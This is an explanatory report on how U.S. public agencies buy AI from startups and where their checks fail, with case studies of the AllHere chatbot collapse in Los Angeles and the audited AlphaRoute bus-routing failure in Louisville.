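# Due diligence failures when public agencies buy AI products from startups

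## How public agencies buy AI and what they are supposed to check

Most artificial intelligence used by government in the United States enters through public procurement, the process by which governments obtain goods and services from outside suppliers. School districts, cities, police forces and benefits agencies seldom build their own systems. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* and found that five of the cities had no capacity to develop AI themselves. Many of the sellers are startups, which are young, usually investor-funded companies with short trading records. Due diligence means the checks a buyer makes on a vendor, its product and the product's fit to the task before committing money.

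Some of these purchases fail because the vendor runs out of cash or the product does not do what the sales presentation promised. By then the agency has spent public money and perhaps reorganised its work around the tool. It is easier to say what the agency should have found out beforehand than whether it could have. Some facts are in public records or can be learned with a phone call, and an agency that did not check them was careless. Other facts are known only to the vendor, or cannot be known at signing because nobody has yet run the product on that agency's data. An agency that could not have known what it needed to know should have had a better contract or made a smaller first purchase.

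### An ordinary purchase in six steps

The rules depend on who is buying and whose money they are spending. Federal agencies mostly follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Local bodies spending federal grants follow a separate set of federal standards, and state and local law covers the rest. Competitive purchases follow much the same sequence everywhere. Johnson and colleagues found that cities tended to follow six steps, though not every city took every step, and that cities buy AI through the same process they use to buy school buses.

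The agency begins by stating what problem it has, whom the problem affects, and what would count as solving it. Later checks depend on this statement, since the agency cannot test a product against requirements it never wrote down. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that companies sometimes introduced AI to agencies that had no specific requirement for it.

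The agency then solicits offers. For AI, it usually issues a request for proposals (RFP), a public call describing its needs, and scores the competing written offers. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procurement methods* requires agencies to give public notice of a grant-funded RFP and to list the evaluation factors and their relative importance in it. The other formal method, sealed bidding, awards a fixed-price contract to the lowest responsible bidder. It requires a complete specification, which an agency buying AI for the first time may struggle to write.

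In the third step, review and award, staff score the proposals. A procurement specialist showed Johnson and colleagues how this worked for an earlier IT purchase in her city. Ten evaluators gave each vendor 1 to 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to pick three vendors for a live demonstration. The scores were therefore based on what vendors had written, and most vendors were eliminated before the demonstration. At this stage the buyer must also check responsibility, which means determining whether the vendor has the money, record and capacity to perform. For grant-funded purchases, the buyer must consider integrity, past performance, and financial and technical resources under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General procurement standards*, but that list does not include a test of the product.

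The fourth step is the contract, which sets the price, the duration and sometimes the support the vendor owes. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor discovered that it had agreed to a maximum of five support calls. When vendors kept systems behind a paywall, the cities in the study could not use them until they had signed. Employees in several cities regretted terms they had negotiated before any harm was visible.

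The next step is adoption, when staff connect the tool to the agency's data, learn to use it and make it available to the public. The agency should run an acceptance test at this point, which the product must pass before the agency accepts delivery and pays. A pilot, a limited use meant to inform the decision to buy or expand, should come earlier. In the last step, contract management, the agency monitors performance, deals with incidents and decides whether to renew. Federal grant rules require buyers to make sure contractors meet the terms of their contracts. If those terms contain no accuracy figure, the contract manager has little to enforce.

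### Routes that skip steps

A sole-source contract goes to one vendor without competition, on the ground that only that vendor can do the work. Grant rules also allow noncompetitive awards in an emergency, with written approval from the funding agency, or when a solicitation has drawn too little competition. Cities often use such waivers. *Pittsburgh's no-bid contracts, explained* (Wolfson, 2026) analysed more than 250 contracts that went to the city council with bidding waivers between 2020 and the third quarter of 2026. They came to about $43 million, a small fraction of city spending, and software was the most common use. *City Contracts* (Wong, Palmer and Wysong, 2026), a report by the city auditors of Berkeley, California, found 94 contracts without documented competition in fiscal year 2024 alone, also worth $43 million. Of that year's waivers, 38 percent did not clearly meet the city's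 own criteria. Neither count separates AI from other purchases, so they give little indication of how much AI cities buy without competition.

The Berkeley audit also found that service contracts that began below the threshold for council approval later grew through amendments, by $218,026 on average, with no competition for the added work. A small trial of a startup's product could become a large contract in the same way.

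Piggyback contracts let an agency buy on terms that another government has negotiated with the vendor. Grant rules encourage shared purchasing and count it as competition. The first government did hold a competition, but designed it around its own needs, and the second buyer often accepts the terms unchanged.

Staff may also buy products below a cost threshold without competition or central review, often with a government purchasing card. The Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Guidance for Federal Grants* (2025) puts the usual federal threshold for these "micro-purchases" at $15,000, and local bodies can certify a higher one, up to $50,000. In a city that has raised its threshold to $50,000, a one-year subscription at $40,000 needs no competing quote, only a documented reason to think the price is fair. For purchases between the micro-purchase threshold and $350,000, agencies need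 only get quotes from an adequate number of suppliers. A procurement director told Johnson and colleagues that thresholds exist to "triage risk" by dollar value. That may work tolerably for furniture, but it works badly for a free transcription tool that sends residents' information to its maker, a case that another city's IT leader described.

AI products that agencies get for free can bypass the review that a purchase would trigger. In 2018 the public learned that New Orleans police had been using predictive software from Palantir, by then a large data-analysis company. According to *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025), the deal did not trigger council debate and approval because Palantir had donated the software. Key officials did not know about the partnership. A free trial carries the same risk if staff start to rely on the tool before anyone has reviewed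 it. Some cities have closed this gap, including one that requires central procurement review and a contract even for in-kind donations.

AI can also arrive in software the agency already has. Eslami, Heidari and colleagues (2025), in *Procuring Public-Sector AI*, warn local governments that a vendor may "upgrade" an installed product with AI features without the buyer's knowledge, or use AI to carry out services that the contract describes differently. With an upgrade, the agency makes no purchasing decision, and its review of the original product, perhaps years earlier, did not cover the AI features.

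Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches cities without a request for proposals (RFP). They base this on interviews and city documents from a sample that leans towards large cities, and nobody has counted the purchases. Even so, a reform that only improves RFPs will miss a good part of the AI that agencies use.

### Vendor, product and fit

Due diligence on an AI purchase should cover the contractor, what the product can do in general, and what it will do for this buyer. Buyers easily mistake a good answer about one for an answer about another. Procurement law already separates the contractor from the bid. Responsibility "is an attribute of the contractor", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Responsibility Determinations Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation*, while price and qualifications belong to the bid. For AI, buyers also need to separate the two questions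 about the product, both of which fall under the bid.

| Object | What the buyer examines | Failure if nobody looks |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Accounts, cash in hand, dependence on a few customers, references, conflicts of interest | The company collapses mid-contract, or wins through a connection and cannot do the work |
| Product | Whether the tool does what the vendor claims | The tool misses cases or raises false alarms wherever anyone uses it |
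| Fit | Whether the tool works on this agency's data, with its staff and for its public | A tool that works elsewhere fails here |

The collapse of AllHere, which built a chatbot for the Los Angeles school district, was a failure of the vendor. But a credit check would not have helped the buyer of a weapon detector that cannot tell a knife from a laptop, because financially sound companies can sell faulty products too.

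Existing rules cover the vendor best and give less attention to the product. Grant standards set out conflicts of interest in some detail, barring an employee from taking part in an award if a family member, a partner or a prospective employer has a financial interest in the company. Johnson and colleagues found that city IT reviewers typically check security, usability, ease of set-up and compatibility with existing systems, and assume that the software does its job. Those checks make sense for a payroll program, but they don't cover whether a prediction is any good.

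Fit is the hardest of the three to assign to anyone. According to *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of vendor-controlled early warning systems in education, the vendor knows the model's features, training data and targets, the institution knows its students and how much advising it can offer, and the contract prevents either side from using the other's knowledge in its decisions. Eslami and colleagues give the example of a camera system for finding potholes, which might work well in neighbourhoods with newly paved roads and badly in others. An accuracy figure from another city would not reveal that difference, so someone has to test the system on local streets.

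### Why startups and AI are hard to check

A two-year-old company has at most two years of accounts, and an outside auditor may never have examined them. Its references may be a few customers who are still piloting the product. Investors' money can keep the company running when sales would not, so a busy office is weak evidence of a sound business. The product is often unfinished too, so the agency is buying the existing software and a plan for the rest.

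The law gives buyers limited help in vetting startups. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *General standards* (text effective March 2026), a federal contractor needs adequate financial resources "or the ability to obtain them". For a startup, that may depend on whether investors will fund another round. Under the same standards, a lack of relevant performance history cannot by itself make a company responsible or nonresponsible, with a narrow exception. Local buyers spending grant money face a related limit, since demanding "unnecessary experience" counts as restricting competition. These rules keep markets open to newcomers, which is a reasonable aim, but a buyer who cannot ask for a long record has to find other evidence, which the rules do not supply.

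AI is harder to check than ordinary software. Programmers write the rules of conventional software by hand, and a tester can often trace a wrong output to a faulty line. A machine-learning system derives its rules from data, and even its developers may be unable to follow them, so a buyer needs to know how often it is wrong. Suppose a tool errs in one case out of twenty, and its errors are independent of each other. A ten-case demonstration will show no errors about 60 percent of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). A buyer who wanted a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error would need 59 cases, and many more to estimate the rate with any precision. The rate also depends on the data, and it can change after the purchase because the vendor changes the model or because conditions no longer match the training data. A test passed before the purchase may therefore reveal little about performance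 months later. GAO lists declining performance among the concerns that lawmakers and others have raised.

Few agencies have people who can do this work. Federal officials told GAO that they had trouble getting data scientists and other technical experts to evaluate proposals. Some city employees did not know what to ask. One team bought a chatbot service without discussing the risk of wrong information with the vendor. Others asked for performance figures but could not tell whether the results were good.

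A company selling an AI product knows more about it than the agency buying it, including how often the product fails and how many months of cash the company has left. Economists call this information asymmetry. A weak seller can copy most of what a strong one shows, since a polished demonstration and a confident proposal cost little compared with a working system. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will tend to choose on price, which favours the company that spent less on making the product work. A weak seller cannot easily produce a good result on cases that the buyer picked and the seller has not seen. For a startup without accounts or references, such a test is probably the most informative check available, though on a small purchase it may cost more than the tool.

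Contracts can cover part of what checks miss, but nobody can list every failure in advance. Indemnification, a promise to cover the other party's losses from specified claims, is also worth little if the company making it has no money left, so checking the vendor still matters when the contract looks strong.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Much of what outsiders know about these purchases comes from records that exist because something went wrong. A collapsed company's papers can show in unusual detail what a buyer would have learned by asking for its accounts, but they cover only that company. Auditors who arrive after a failure can compare contracts and emails with the agency's own rules. Because they know the outcome, warning signs look clearer to them than they did to the staff at the time.

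Field measurements show how well a product works in use. If police log what they find after each alert from a detector, anyone can compute its precision, the share of alerts that are correct. The detector's misses are much harder to count, because usually nobody logs a weapon that went unnoticed. Lawsuits can uncover design documents and error records that no vendor would volunteer, but the parties choose what to seek, and a settlement may end the case before a court decides what happened. Tests before launch are the most direct evidence of whether the buyer could have known about a problem, since the results were available before the public encountered the product, but they don't cover whatever the testers left out. Vendors' disclosure forms and interviews with buyers cover ordinary purchases as well as disasters, but they rely on what people choose to report.

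The available cases are skewed towards failures, because failures attract auditors, reporters and plaintiffs, while few people have reason to write about a tool that works. Some failures also go unreported. People wrongly turned away by a system may never complain if they don't know that software was involved. Better record-keeping by buyers would help, but GAO found that the four federal agencies whose purchases it examined in depth were not systematically collecting lessons from them, good or bad. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many purchases there were, and staff may not know. One city employee told Johnson and colleagues that the city "has never purchased anything AI related", although others who worked for the same city said that it had.

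## The AllHere chatbot in Los Angeles: a vendor that collapsed

AllHere Education had mostly sold text-messaging services to schools when the Los Angeles Unified School District hired it in 2023 to build an AI chatbot for students and parents. Less than three months after the launch, the company furloughed most of its staff because of its finances. Prosecutors later charged its founder with lying to investors, and the FBI searched the home of the superintendent who had promoted the chatbot. The criminal case has made an unusual amount of information about the vendor's accounts public, but the district has published much less about what it checked before signing.

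### From text messages to a $6.2 million contract

Joanna Smith-Griffin, a former teacher at a Boston charter school, founded AllHere in 2016. Its first product gave teachers lists of the students most likely to become chronically absent. Educators told her the lists weren't much help, according to LA School Report, a local education news site, and she switched to an automated service that texted parents personalised "nudges". Investors put about $12 million into the company, but its known sales to schools were small. LA School Report found a payment of $49,390 from a district in Brownsville, Texas, and one of similar size from Broward County, Florida, in GovSpend, which tracks government contracts.

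In October 2022, the school board of Miami-Dade County, Florida, awarded AllHere a larger contract for its text service, worth $1.89 million over three years. Alberto Carvalho had run the Miami-Dade schools until he became superintendent in Los Angeles earlier that year. He has said he had no part in the award, although the bidding began while he was still in charge, according to Keierleber and Moore's *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal* (2026), an article for the education news outlet The 74.

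Debra Kerr, a saleswoman who connects education technology companies with schools, represented AllHere and had known Carvalho since his Miami years. Her son Richard, an AllHere account manager, told The 74 that he had pitched the company to school leaders in Los Angeles. A former district employee gave the outlet a calendar invitation from Kerr for an hour-long "AllHere Meeting" at district headquarters on 18 January 2023. The invitees included Smith-Griffin and district staff who worked in communications, marketing, partnerships and fundraising. Keierleber and Moore do not name Carvalho or anyone from purchasing or IT among them. The 74 could not confirm whether the meeting took place or what it covered.

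The following month, the district issued its request for a company to build the chatbot, Education Week (2024) reported. Agencies often talk to vendors before writing an RFP, partly to learn what the market can supply, so an early meeting is not improper in itself. It becomes a problem if one company helps shape the request or gets advance notice that its rivals do not. The invitation alone is not enough to show that either happened.

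LAUSD's *Cone of Silence* rule bars bidders from contacting officials about a contract after the district releases a solicitation and before it publicly posts the recommended award. If the same rule was in force in 2023, a January meeting would have fallen just before that period.

The school board approved the contract in June 2023, and it began on 1 July, according to Seshadri's timeline for the news site EdSource. It was worth up to $6.2 million, with an initial two-year term and options to extend. The maximum value was more than three times the Miami-Dade award and about 125 times the Brownsville payment, for a kind of product AllHere had not built before.

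Kerr later claimed a commission of $630,000, about a tenth of the contract's value, for her work in closing the deal. Ding and Watson (2026) report in *2 years after $3 million deal with bankrupt chatbot firm* that, by her account, AllHere never paid it. The federal grant standards do not list friendship with a vendor's representative as a conflict of interest. A careful buyer would still want to know about the friendship and a commission of that size before anyone scored the bids. In September 2024, The 74 asked the district for any conflict-of-interest forms from AllHere or district staff, and it had received no answer by March 2026.

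### Whether the district held a competition

A district spokesperson said the AllHere contract went through a "rigorous and competitive RFP", in a statement carried by LAist, a public radio newsroom in Los Angeles. LA School Report also called the contract competitively bid when it covered AllHere's troubles in June 2024, and Education Week's date for the RFP fits that account. On this evidence, the district issued an RFP rather than making a sole-source award. However, the reporters may have relied on the district's own description, and none of these accounts names a losing bidder.

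Bid records would show how much competition AllHere faced. In September 2024, The 74 asked the school district for every proposal and for the documents in which the district judged AllHere's qualifications. On 11 February 2026, 17 months later, a paralegal in the district's legal office wrote back to ask whether the outlet still wanted them. Without those records, outsiders cannot tell whether AllHere beat several strong companies or was the only bidder, whether the district made a responsibility check, or which documents it used.

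The district also said no off-the-shelf product did what it wanted, so its evaluators were comparing plans for a chatbot that nobody had built. This made each bidder's record and finances more important than they would have been for a finished product.

### Launch and collapse

The district used the name "Ed" for both a chatbot and a web portal. The chatbot, an animated sun, was supposed to answer questions about grades, attendance, school buses and much else. The portal gathered student information and district resources in one place. According to Keierleber's *Whistleblower* (2024), which draws on a copy of the contract, AllHere worked as a consultant and the district kept the rights to the chatbot. Keierleber's *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data* (2024) reports that Los Angeles would receive a 2 percent royalty if other districts bought the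 tool. If the royalty applied to the sale price, AllHere would have had to sell $150 million worth for the district to recover the $3 million it eventually paid.

Carvalho unveiled Ed on 20 March 2024 at an event with California's governor and the mayor of Los Angeles. The district said it would be available immediately to 55,000 students in 101 schools and to everyone by the autumn. In April he and Smith-Griffin promoted it together at an education technology conference in San Diego, where he said it would speak 100 languages and turn the district into 540,000 "schools of one".

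On 14 June AllHere announced that its board had furloughed most of its roughly 50 employees because of its "current financial position". Smith-Griffin had left by then or soon after. The district's account of what happened next changed over several weeks. In late June a spokesperson said that several companies wanted to buy AllHere and that a successor would continue the service. On 3 July the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that the district had unplugged the chatbot on 14 June. The 74 asked for documents showing that it had gone offline that day but got no reply.

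That September AllHere entered Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a court-appointed trustee sells what is left of a company to pay its creditors. The largest creditor was Kerr, who claimed the disputed commission. In November the Miami-Dade district moved to bar AllHere from doing business with it for three years because the company had abandoned its contract there. AllHere's older, simpler text-messaging service had failed along with the chatbot, so its buyers were no safer than Los Angeles.

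### The founder's figures and what a buyer could have checked

Federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment on 19 November 2024 charging Smith-Griffin with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. She pleaded not guilty that December. The figures below are allegations, untested in court, about what she told potential investors in the spring of 2021. They come from *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*, a summary by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York.

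| Item | What investors allegedly heard | Prosecutors' figure | How a district could check such a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2020 | About $3.7 million | About $11,000 | Audited accounts, or the payment records of public customers |
| Cash on hand | About $2.5 million | About $494,000 | A recent audited balance sheet, or confirmation from the bank |
| Customers | New York City's education department and Atlanta Public Schools, among others | No contract with either | A phone call to each one's purchasing office |

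The customer list was the easiest of these to check. A caller could have found the supposed customers' phone numbers independently, and the people answering would have had no reason to protect AllHere. Both supposed customers are public bodies, so a records request would also have worked. In *AllHere Chatbot Scandal Shows How Not to Deploy AI*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Butcher and Smith (2026) cite the case as proof that school staff need help with AI. Staff may well need that help, but they could have found out whether Atlanta was a customer without knowing anything about AI.

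Revenue would have been harder to check. If AllHere had no audited accounts, a buyer could have noted that and asked for tax returns or bank statements. Documents passed on by the founder are also weaker evidence than documents sent directly by an auditor or a bank. According to prosecutors, when investors and an outside accountant found that the numbers did not match, Smith-Griffin created a fake email account in the name of AllHere's financial consultant and used it to send more false documents to her largest investor. If that is true, a district that asked her for accounts might have received forgeries too.

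These checks might have achieved less in Los Angeles than the table suggests. The table describes a sales pitch to investors two years before the district signed. Nobody has published AllHere's proposal to the district, so it is not clear that the company made the same claims there. By early 2023 AllHere had also raised more money and had a real customer of some size in Miami-Dade. A reference call to Miami would have confirmed a genuine contract, though it was only months old and covered text messages. The prosecutors allege that the false statements continued until the collapse in June 2024, but their summary gives no revenue or cash figures for the months when Los Angeles was choosing a vendor.

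A current set of accounts would probably have been more useful to the district than an investigation into past fraud. Assuming each employee cost $100,000 a year, a staff of fifty would have cost AllHere $5 million annually, more than Los Angeles paid it in total. Unless other customers were paying a good deal, the company needed investors' money to keep going. The district could have asked how many months of that money remained, and honest accounts might have shown the problem.

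The district also could not safely treat venture backing as proof that investors had checked AllHere's books. Prosecutors say that investors put in nearly $10 million on the basis of false figures and discovered the discrepancy by accident. One private equity investor, whom Smith-Griffin had asked for another $35 million, decided against investing, but prosecutors do not say why.

### Losses to investors and losses to the district

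The charges accuse Smith-Griffin of defrauding investors, not the Los Angeles or Miami-Dade school districts. A conviction would not establish that either district paid for work it never received. Los Angeles could even have benefited from the alleged fraud, since the investors' money may have helped pay the engineers who built Ed.

The district had spent about $3 million of the $6.2 million when the company failed, and its officials say the payments were appropriate for the work performed. The Los Angeles Times, in *Founder of company that created LAUSD chatbot charged with fraud*, judged the financial damage limited for a district with an $18.4 billion budget. Parents and students could still use the portal to look up grades and test scores after the chatbot was gone.

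The district's claim that it got its money's worth is hard to check. In 2024, The 74 asked for the purchase orders, invoices and payment records, which would show how much of the $3 million was spent on the portal and how much on the chatbot, which is now switched off. By March 2026 the district appeared ready to provide them but had not done so. Those invoices would not include staff time or disruption at the schools, and there is no public estimate of either.

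Carvalho called the indictment's allegations, if true, "a disturbing and disappointing house of cards". His description applies to the vendor, and prosecutors had no reason to examine whether the chatbot worked or whether it protected the students who used it. The main evidence on student protection comes from a former employee.

### How the chatbot handled student data

Chris Whiteley was AllHere's senior director of software engineering until the company laid him off in April 2024. He says he warned the district, its inspector general and state education officials about Ed's handling of student records, and heard nothing back until he went to the press. His account concerns the prompts, the text that Ed sent to an outside language model each time somebody typed a question.

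According to Whiteley, every prompt included students' personal information, whether or not the question called for it. If a parent with ten children asked about the youngest child's timetable, the chatbot would have processed data about all ten. When someone typed only "Hello", it replied with the student's grades and progress towards graduation. Whiteley also said that AllHere shared prompts with other companies unnecessarily, and that seven out of eight requests went to servers abroad, in countries such as Japan, Sweden and Australia. If he is right, Ed violated data minimisation, the security principle that a system should handle only the personal data a task requires.

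Whiteley had left the company on bad terms and described his treatment there as abusive, so his claims call for some caution. But he also gave The 74 source code that, according to Keierleber, outlined how a Microsoft AI service processed prompts on foreign servers. This makes the claim about overseas processing the best supported of the three. Whiteley told the Los Angeles Times that he knew of no breach that had exposed anyone's information. AllHere denied the allegations to the district, according to Carvalho. That June, hackers offered for sale Los Angeles student records stolen from an account with the cloud storage company Snowflake, but the district said its investigation had found no connection to AllHere or Ed.

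The district replied that its contract barred AllHere from storing student data outside the United States without written consent. But Whiteley's complaint was mainly about processing, and a company can process data on a foreign server without storing it there. The contract also required AllHere to follow the district's security policies, which included an instruction to staff not to put confidential information into AI prompts. Carvalho acknowledged that the shortcuts Whiteley described would breach the contract if they happened.

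The district had "closely reviewed the platform" for compliance with privacy law throughout its development, according to a statement quoted in EdSurge's *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (2024). A review of policies and contract language could have missed everything Whiteley described. A tester would have had a good chance of finding it by signing in with a dummy student's account, typing "Hello", and reading the traffic to see what the software sent and where. This would have required the vendor's cooperation or access to its logs, but the district owned the product and could have made the test a condition of launch.

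In July 2024 Carvalho promised a task force of independent experts, one of two bodies that were supposed to find out what had gone wrong. It would examine the data allegations and whether the district should strengthen its bidding process. The Los Angeles Times' *Carvalho, who unplugged school AI chatbot, wants task force to tell him* reported that he expected the work to take about three months once the group had assembled. By March 2026 the district had not announced any members or findings.

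The district's inspector general opened an inquiry and interviewed Whiteley by video on 2 July 2024, the day after his allegations appeared. Investigators asked him about data security and the company's finances. Keierleber and Moore checked the office's annual reports for 2024 and 2025, which cover dozens of cases, and found no mention of AllHere. The inspector general stepped down at the end of 2025. Even a finding that the district had done nothing wrong would have helped other school systems, because they could have seen which checks it had made.

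### The two federal matters

The court postponed conferences in the case against the founder, Smith-Griffin, three times in 2025 so that the two sides could work on a possible "disposition", or resolution, which may be a plea agreement. The last postponement, on 25 September 2025, was for 60 days, and by March 2026 nothing further had appeared in the court file. No trial or conviction had been reported by August 2026, and the law presumes Smith-Griffin innocent.

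The other matter became public on 25 February 2026, when FBI agents searched Carvalho's home, the district's headquarters and Kerr's home in Florida. The school board put Carvalho on paid leave two days later. The warrants stayed sealed. Education Week (2026) reported in March that the searches stemmed from an investigation into AllHere. A later Education Week (2026) report cited law enforcement sources who tied the inquiry at least partly to Carvalho's dealings with a subcontractor that had brought the chatbot project to the district. Investigators have also sought records from his years in Miami, according to the Los Angeles Times. As of August, federal authorities had not publicly connected the investigation to AllHere.

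Carvalho resigned on 21 June 2026. PBS's *Los Angeles schools superintendent resigns after FBI search* (2026) noted that prosecutors had not charged him and that he had denied wrongdoing and asked for his job back. In August the district released letters showing that the board had been preparing to vote on dismissing him. LAist's *Newly-released letters show L.A. school board moved to fire Alberto Carvalho* (2026) describes a letter of 8 June in which the board's president alleged over a dozen breaches of district rules, most of them unrelated to the chatbot. Some of the alleged breaches were also of state law.

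Two of the accusations are relevant to the purchase. The board president wrote that Carvalho had accepted $4,633.37 in travel and lodging from AllHere to speak at a conference, and that he had attended dinner events during the procurement. In June, EdSource (2026) had relayed a Los Angeles Times report that AllHere paid for a trip to the White House in 2023. LAist's account of the released letter instead links trips to Washington to another vendor, Hazel Health. The travel money is small compared with a $6.2 million contract. The dinners could matter more, because contact between bidders and officials about a live solicitation would have broken the rule on silence. LAist does not report when the dinners took place, who attended or what they discussed, so its account doesn't establish whether they broke that rule.

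Carvalho's lawyers called the letter a "political hit job". They said that his trips had been public and that earlier district inquiries into AllHere had cleared him of misconduct. They also noted that the board had unanimously renewed his contract in September 2025, more than a year after the collapse. In August they said that an investigation report the district had just released found no evidence that he broke federal law in his dealings with AllHere or any other vendor. Clearing Carvalho would not establish whether anyone had checked AllHere's accounts, and LAist, which quotes the lawyers' description of the report, gives no findings from it on how the district evaluated the company.

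### Vendor, product and fit in Los Angeles

The vendor failure is the best documented, and it ended the project. AllHere was small, depended on investors and, according to Keierleber and Moore, had little or no experience with artificial intelligence. A buyer could have learned most of this in early 2023 from public payment records, a few phone calls and a request for current accounts. The alleged fraud made the company look stronger to investors, but a buyer didn't need to uncover it to see that a text-messaging business was taking on a $6.2 million chatbot project.

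The product is harder to judge. Carvalho maintained after the collapse that the chatbot was "a product that works", citing people he had spoken with rather than test results. Whiteley agreed that it worked, but said it did so "by cheating" on data protection. Neither man gave a figure for how often its answers were right. The product fault with the most evidence is how Ed handled data. The district could not have caught this at signing because the software did not exist yet, but it could have checked during development, or during the trial with about 1,000 students that Education Week says came before the launch.

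Natalie Milman, a professor of educational technology leadership, told Education Week (2026) that districts should test a tool with a smaller group and collect feedback before rolling it out. Los Angeles held a pilot, but then offered the chatbot to 55 times as many students and planned to roll it out district-wide within months. Actual use seems to have been far lower. The district later described use at a small number of schools, each with a sample of students and parents, and in July 2024 the Los Angeles Times had trouble finding anyone who had used the system since its launch. With so few users, the district had little chance to learn how Ed performed across its many languages, or with special education records, before the company failed.

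The district owned the software, but it had also apparently relied on AllHere's employees to supervise the chatbot. After the company collapsed, a district spokesperson said the chatbot would return only when its "human-in-the-loop aspect", meaning oversight by people, was back in place. The district could have discovered this reliance before the launch by asking who would run the chatbot if AllHere's staff were gone.

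## Audits of purchases that went wrong: Louisville's bus routes and Utah's surveillance contract

Los Angeles has published little about how it chose AllHere, but two other public buyers called in auditors after a purchase failed, and the findings are public. In Louisville, Kentucky, the Jefferson County school district hired AlphaRoute, a company that grew out of research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to redesign its school bus routes by computer. On 9 August 2023, the first day of school, some students did not get home until nearly 10 p.m., according to the local television station WDRB. The district then cancelled classes for more than a week. In Utah, the attorney general's office signed a $20.7 million contract in 2019 with Banjo, a startup that promised software to spot emergencies as they happened. The state auditor concluded in 2021 that the software lacked the AI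 Banjo had advertised.

### What auditors can and cannot reconstruct

Besides checking the paperwork against an agency's rules, auditors can interview the people involved to work out who decided what and when. The Louisville school board paid a consulting firm, Prismatic Services, $224,000 to do this and to study the district's wider bus problems, according to Louisville Public Media's *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit*. Prismatic's 248-page report, *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, released in March 2024, draws on 101 interviews, visits to 32 schools to watch buses arrive and leave, and a survey answered by 109 principals.

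Few staff had kept notes of meetings or of the reasons for decisions, so the consultants sometimes had to rely on people's memories. An unusual number of interviewees worried about retaliation. The consultants also found fewer emails than they expected. One district leader told them that staff felt encouraged to text instead, because they thought public-records requests were less likely to reach texts. The district denied encouraging anyone to get around the records law and suggested that the auditors had searched incorrectly.

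Even a complete purchasing file can mislead an auditor. Education Week reported in May 2026 on a lawsuit in which the Los Angeles school district accuses a former IT manager of taking $3 million in kickbacks over four years, while a technology company received $22 million in work. According to the suit, she gave the company high scores to secure its contracts. If so, the scoring sheets would have looked like those from an ordinary competition, and an auditor would have needed bank records to detect a problem.

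Auditors also cannot test how a different vendor would have done. Prismatic called it "indeterminable" whether a more thorough search would have found a company that did better. Louisville introduced a new school choice plan, new start times and new bus routes on the same day, and any other company would have faced the same shortage of drivers. Staff had expected since November 2022 to begin the year with about 550 drivers, not the 650 they wanted, and they had estimates that the choice plan alone would need 100 to 125 more routes.

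### A sole-source award and unchecked references

The district hired AlphaRoute in June 2021 through a sole-source contract. The district's rules allow this only after a designated official determines in writing that competition is not feasible. Prismatic Services found no evidence that anyone had researched the market. AlphaRoute itself had written the letter justifying the award, and the official forms lacked signatures and dates. Prismatic, which also advises districts on routing, knew of several firms offering similar help in 2018–19. The award was fairly ordinary for Louisville, where staff said they used sole-source contracts for almost all professional services.

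Nobody checked AlphaRoute's references either, although news reports had already described problems with its software in Columbus and Cincinnati, according to Louisville Public Media's *Audit reveals JCPS botched transportation rollout*. Boston's school system has said publicly that it used the routing software only "in a limited capacity". Prismatic thought Louisville could probably have learned this at the start by contacting former clients.

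A buyer checking references should ask the vendor for a full list of customers, including those who left, and choose whom to call rather than rely on the satisfied customers the vendor suggests. Louisville could have asked each district how many of AlphaRoute's routes its buses had actually driven, how long before the first day of school it received them, and how late the buses were. Bad answers would have given Louisville reason to allow more time, though they would not have proved AlphaRoute at fault, since a district can spoil a good plan. References also go out of date, so Louisville could have phoned other customers again before each later purchase from AlphaRoute, in February and November 2022 and twice in March 2023.

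Those additions raised the total from $509,167 to $858,167. For the November 2022 work, the district used a data privacy agreement, a document meant to protect student records, instead of its standard services contract. The agreement described the work in one line about optimising school start times and set no delivery dates. AlphaRoute dated its last invoice 20 July 2023, almost three weeks before any child rode the new routes. The district paid in full, and the agreement did not require the routes to pass an acceptance test before payment.

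### Routes that could not run on time

AlphaRoute told the school board that its algorithms and mathematical modelling had produced the proposed start times. Software of this kind, called an optimiser, searches a huge number of possible schedules for one that needs few buses and stays within limits that people set. It need not use machine learning. Whether it is called AI matters less to a buyer than whether the limits are realistic, because unrealistic limits will produce a schedule that looks efficient but that drivers cannot keep to.

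District staff were unsure of some of the limits they entered in a spreadsheet. For the number of seconds a bus needed at each stop, they wrote "60?", and for each student getting on or off, "10?". AlphaRoute's notes changed these to 30 and 5. For a run with 12 stops and 50 students, the district's figures allow about 20 minutes for stopping and boarding, and the revised ones about 10. If the district had guessed right, each such run would finish about ten minutes behind schedule, and a bus making three runs, as most did in the mornings, would reach its third school about half an hour late. AlphaRoute told another television station, WHAS11, that it had made the changes at the district's direction. A final list of settings signed by both sides would have shown who was right, and bus staff could have checked it.

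The planners also lacked good figures on how many students would ride. AlphaRoute asked for ridership data only in June 2023, after the board had approved the start times, and the district apparently sent a list of everyone eligible. About 62,700 students were eligible, but only about 50,300 rode daily in 2022–23, according to state figures. Districts that track ridership often assign more students to a bus than it has seats, because many never board. Louisville could not safely do that without counts, so it had to plan seats for thousands of students who were unlikely to use them.

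The district's transportation staff were most likely to notice such problems, but leaders kept them out of most of the planning and turned down the transportation director when he asked to join. Bus coordinators first saw the finished routes in mid-July and then worked 35 days in a row trying to fix them. Principals and a representative of the drivers' union also raised concerns. Several days before school opened, leaders had a report listing more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late. When one principal's team pointed out that its buses were due more than an hour after dismissal, the central office essentially told them to wait and see what happened on the first day.

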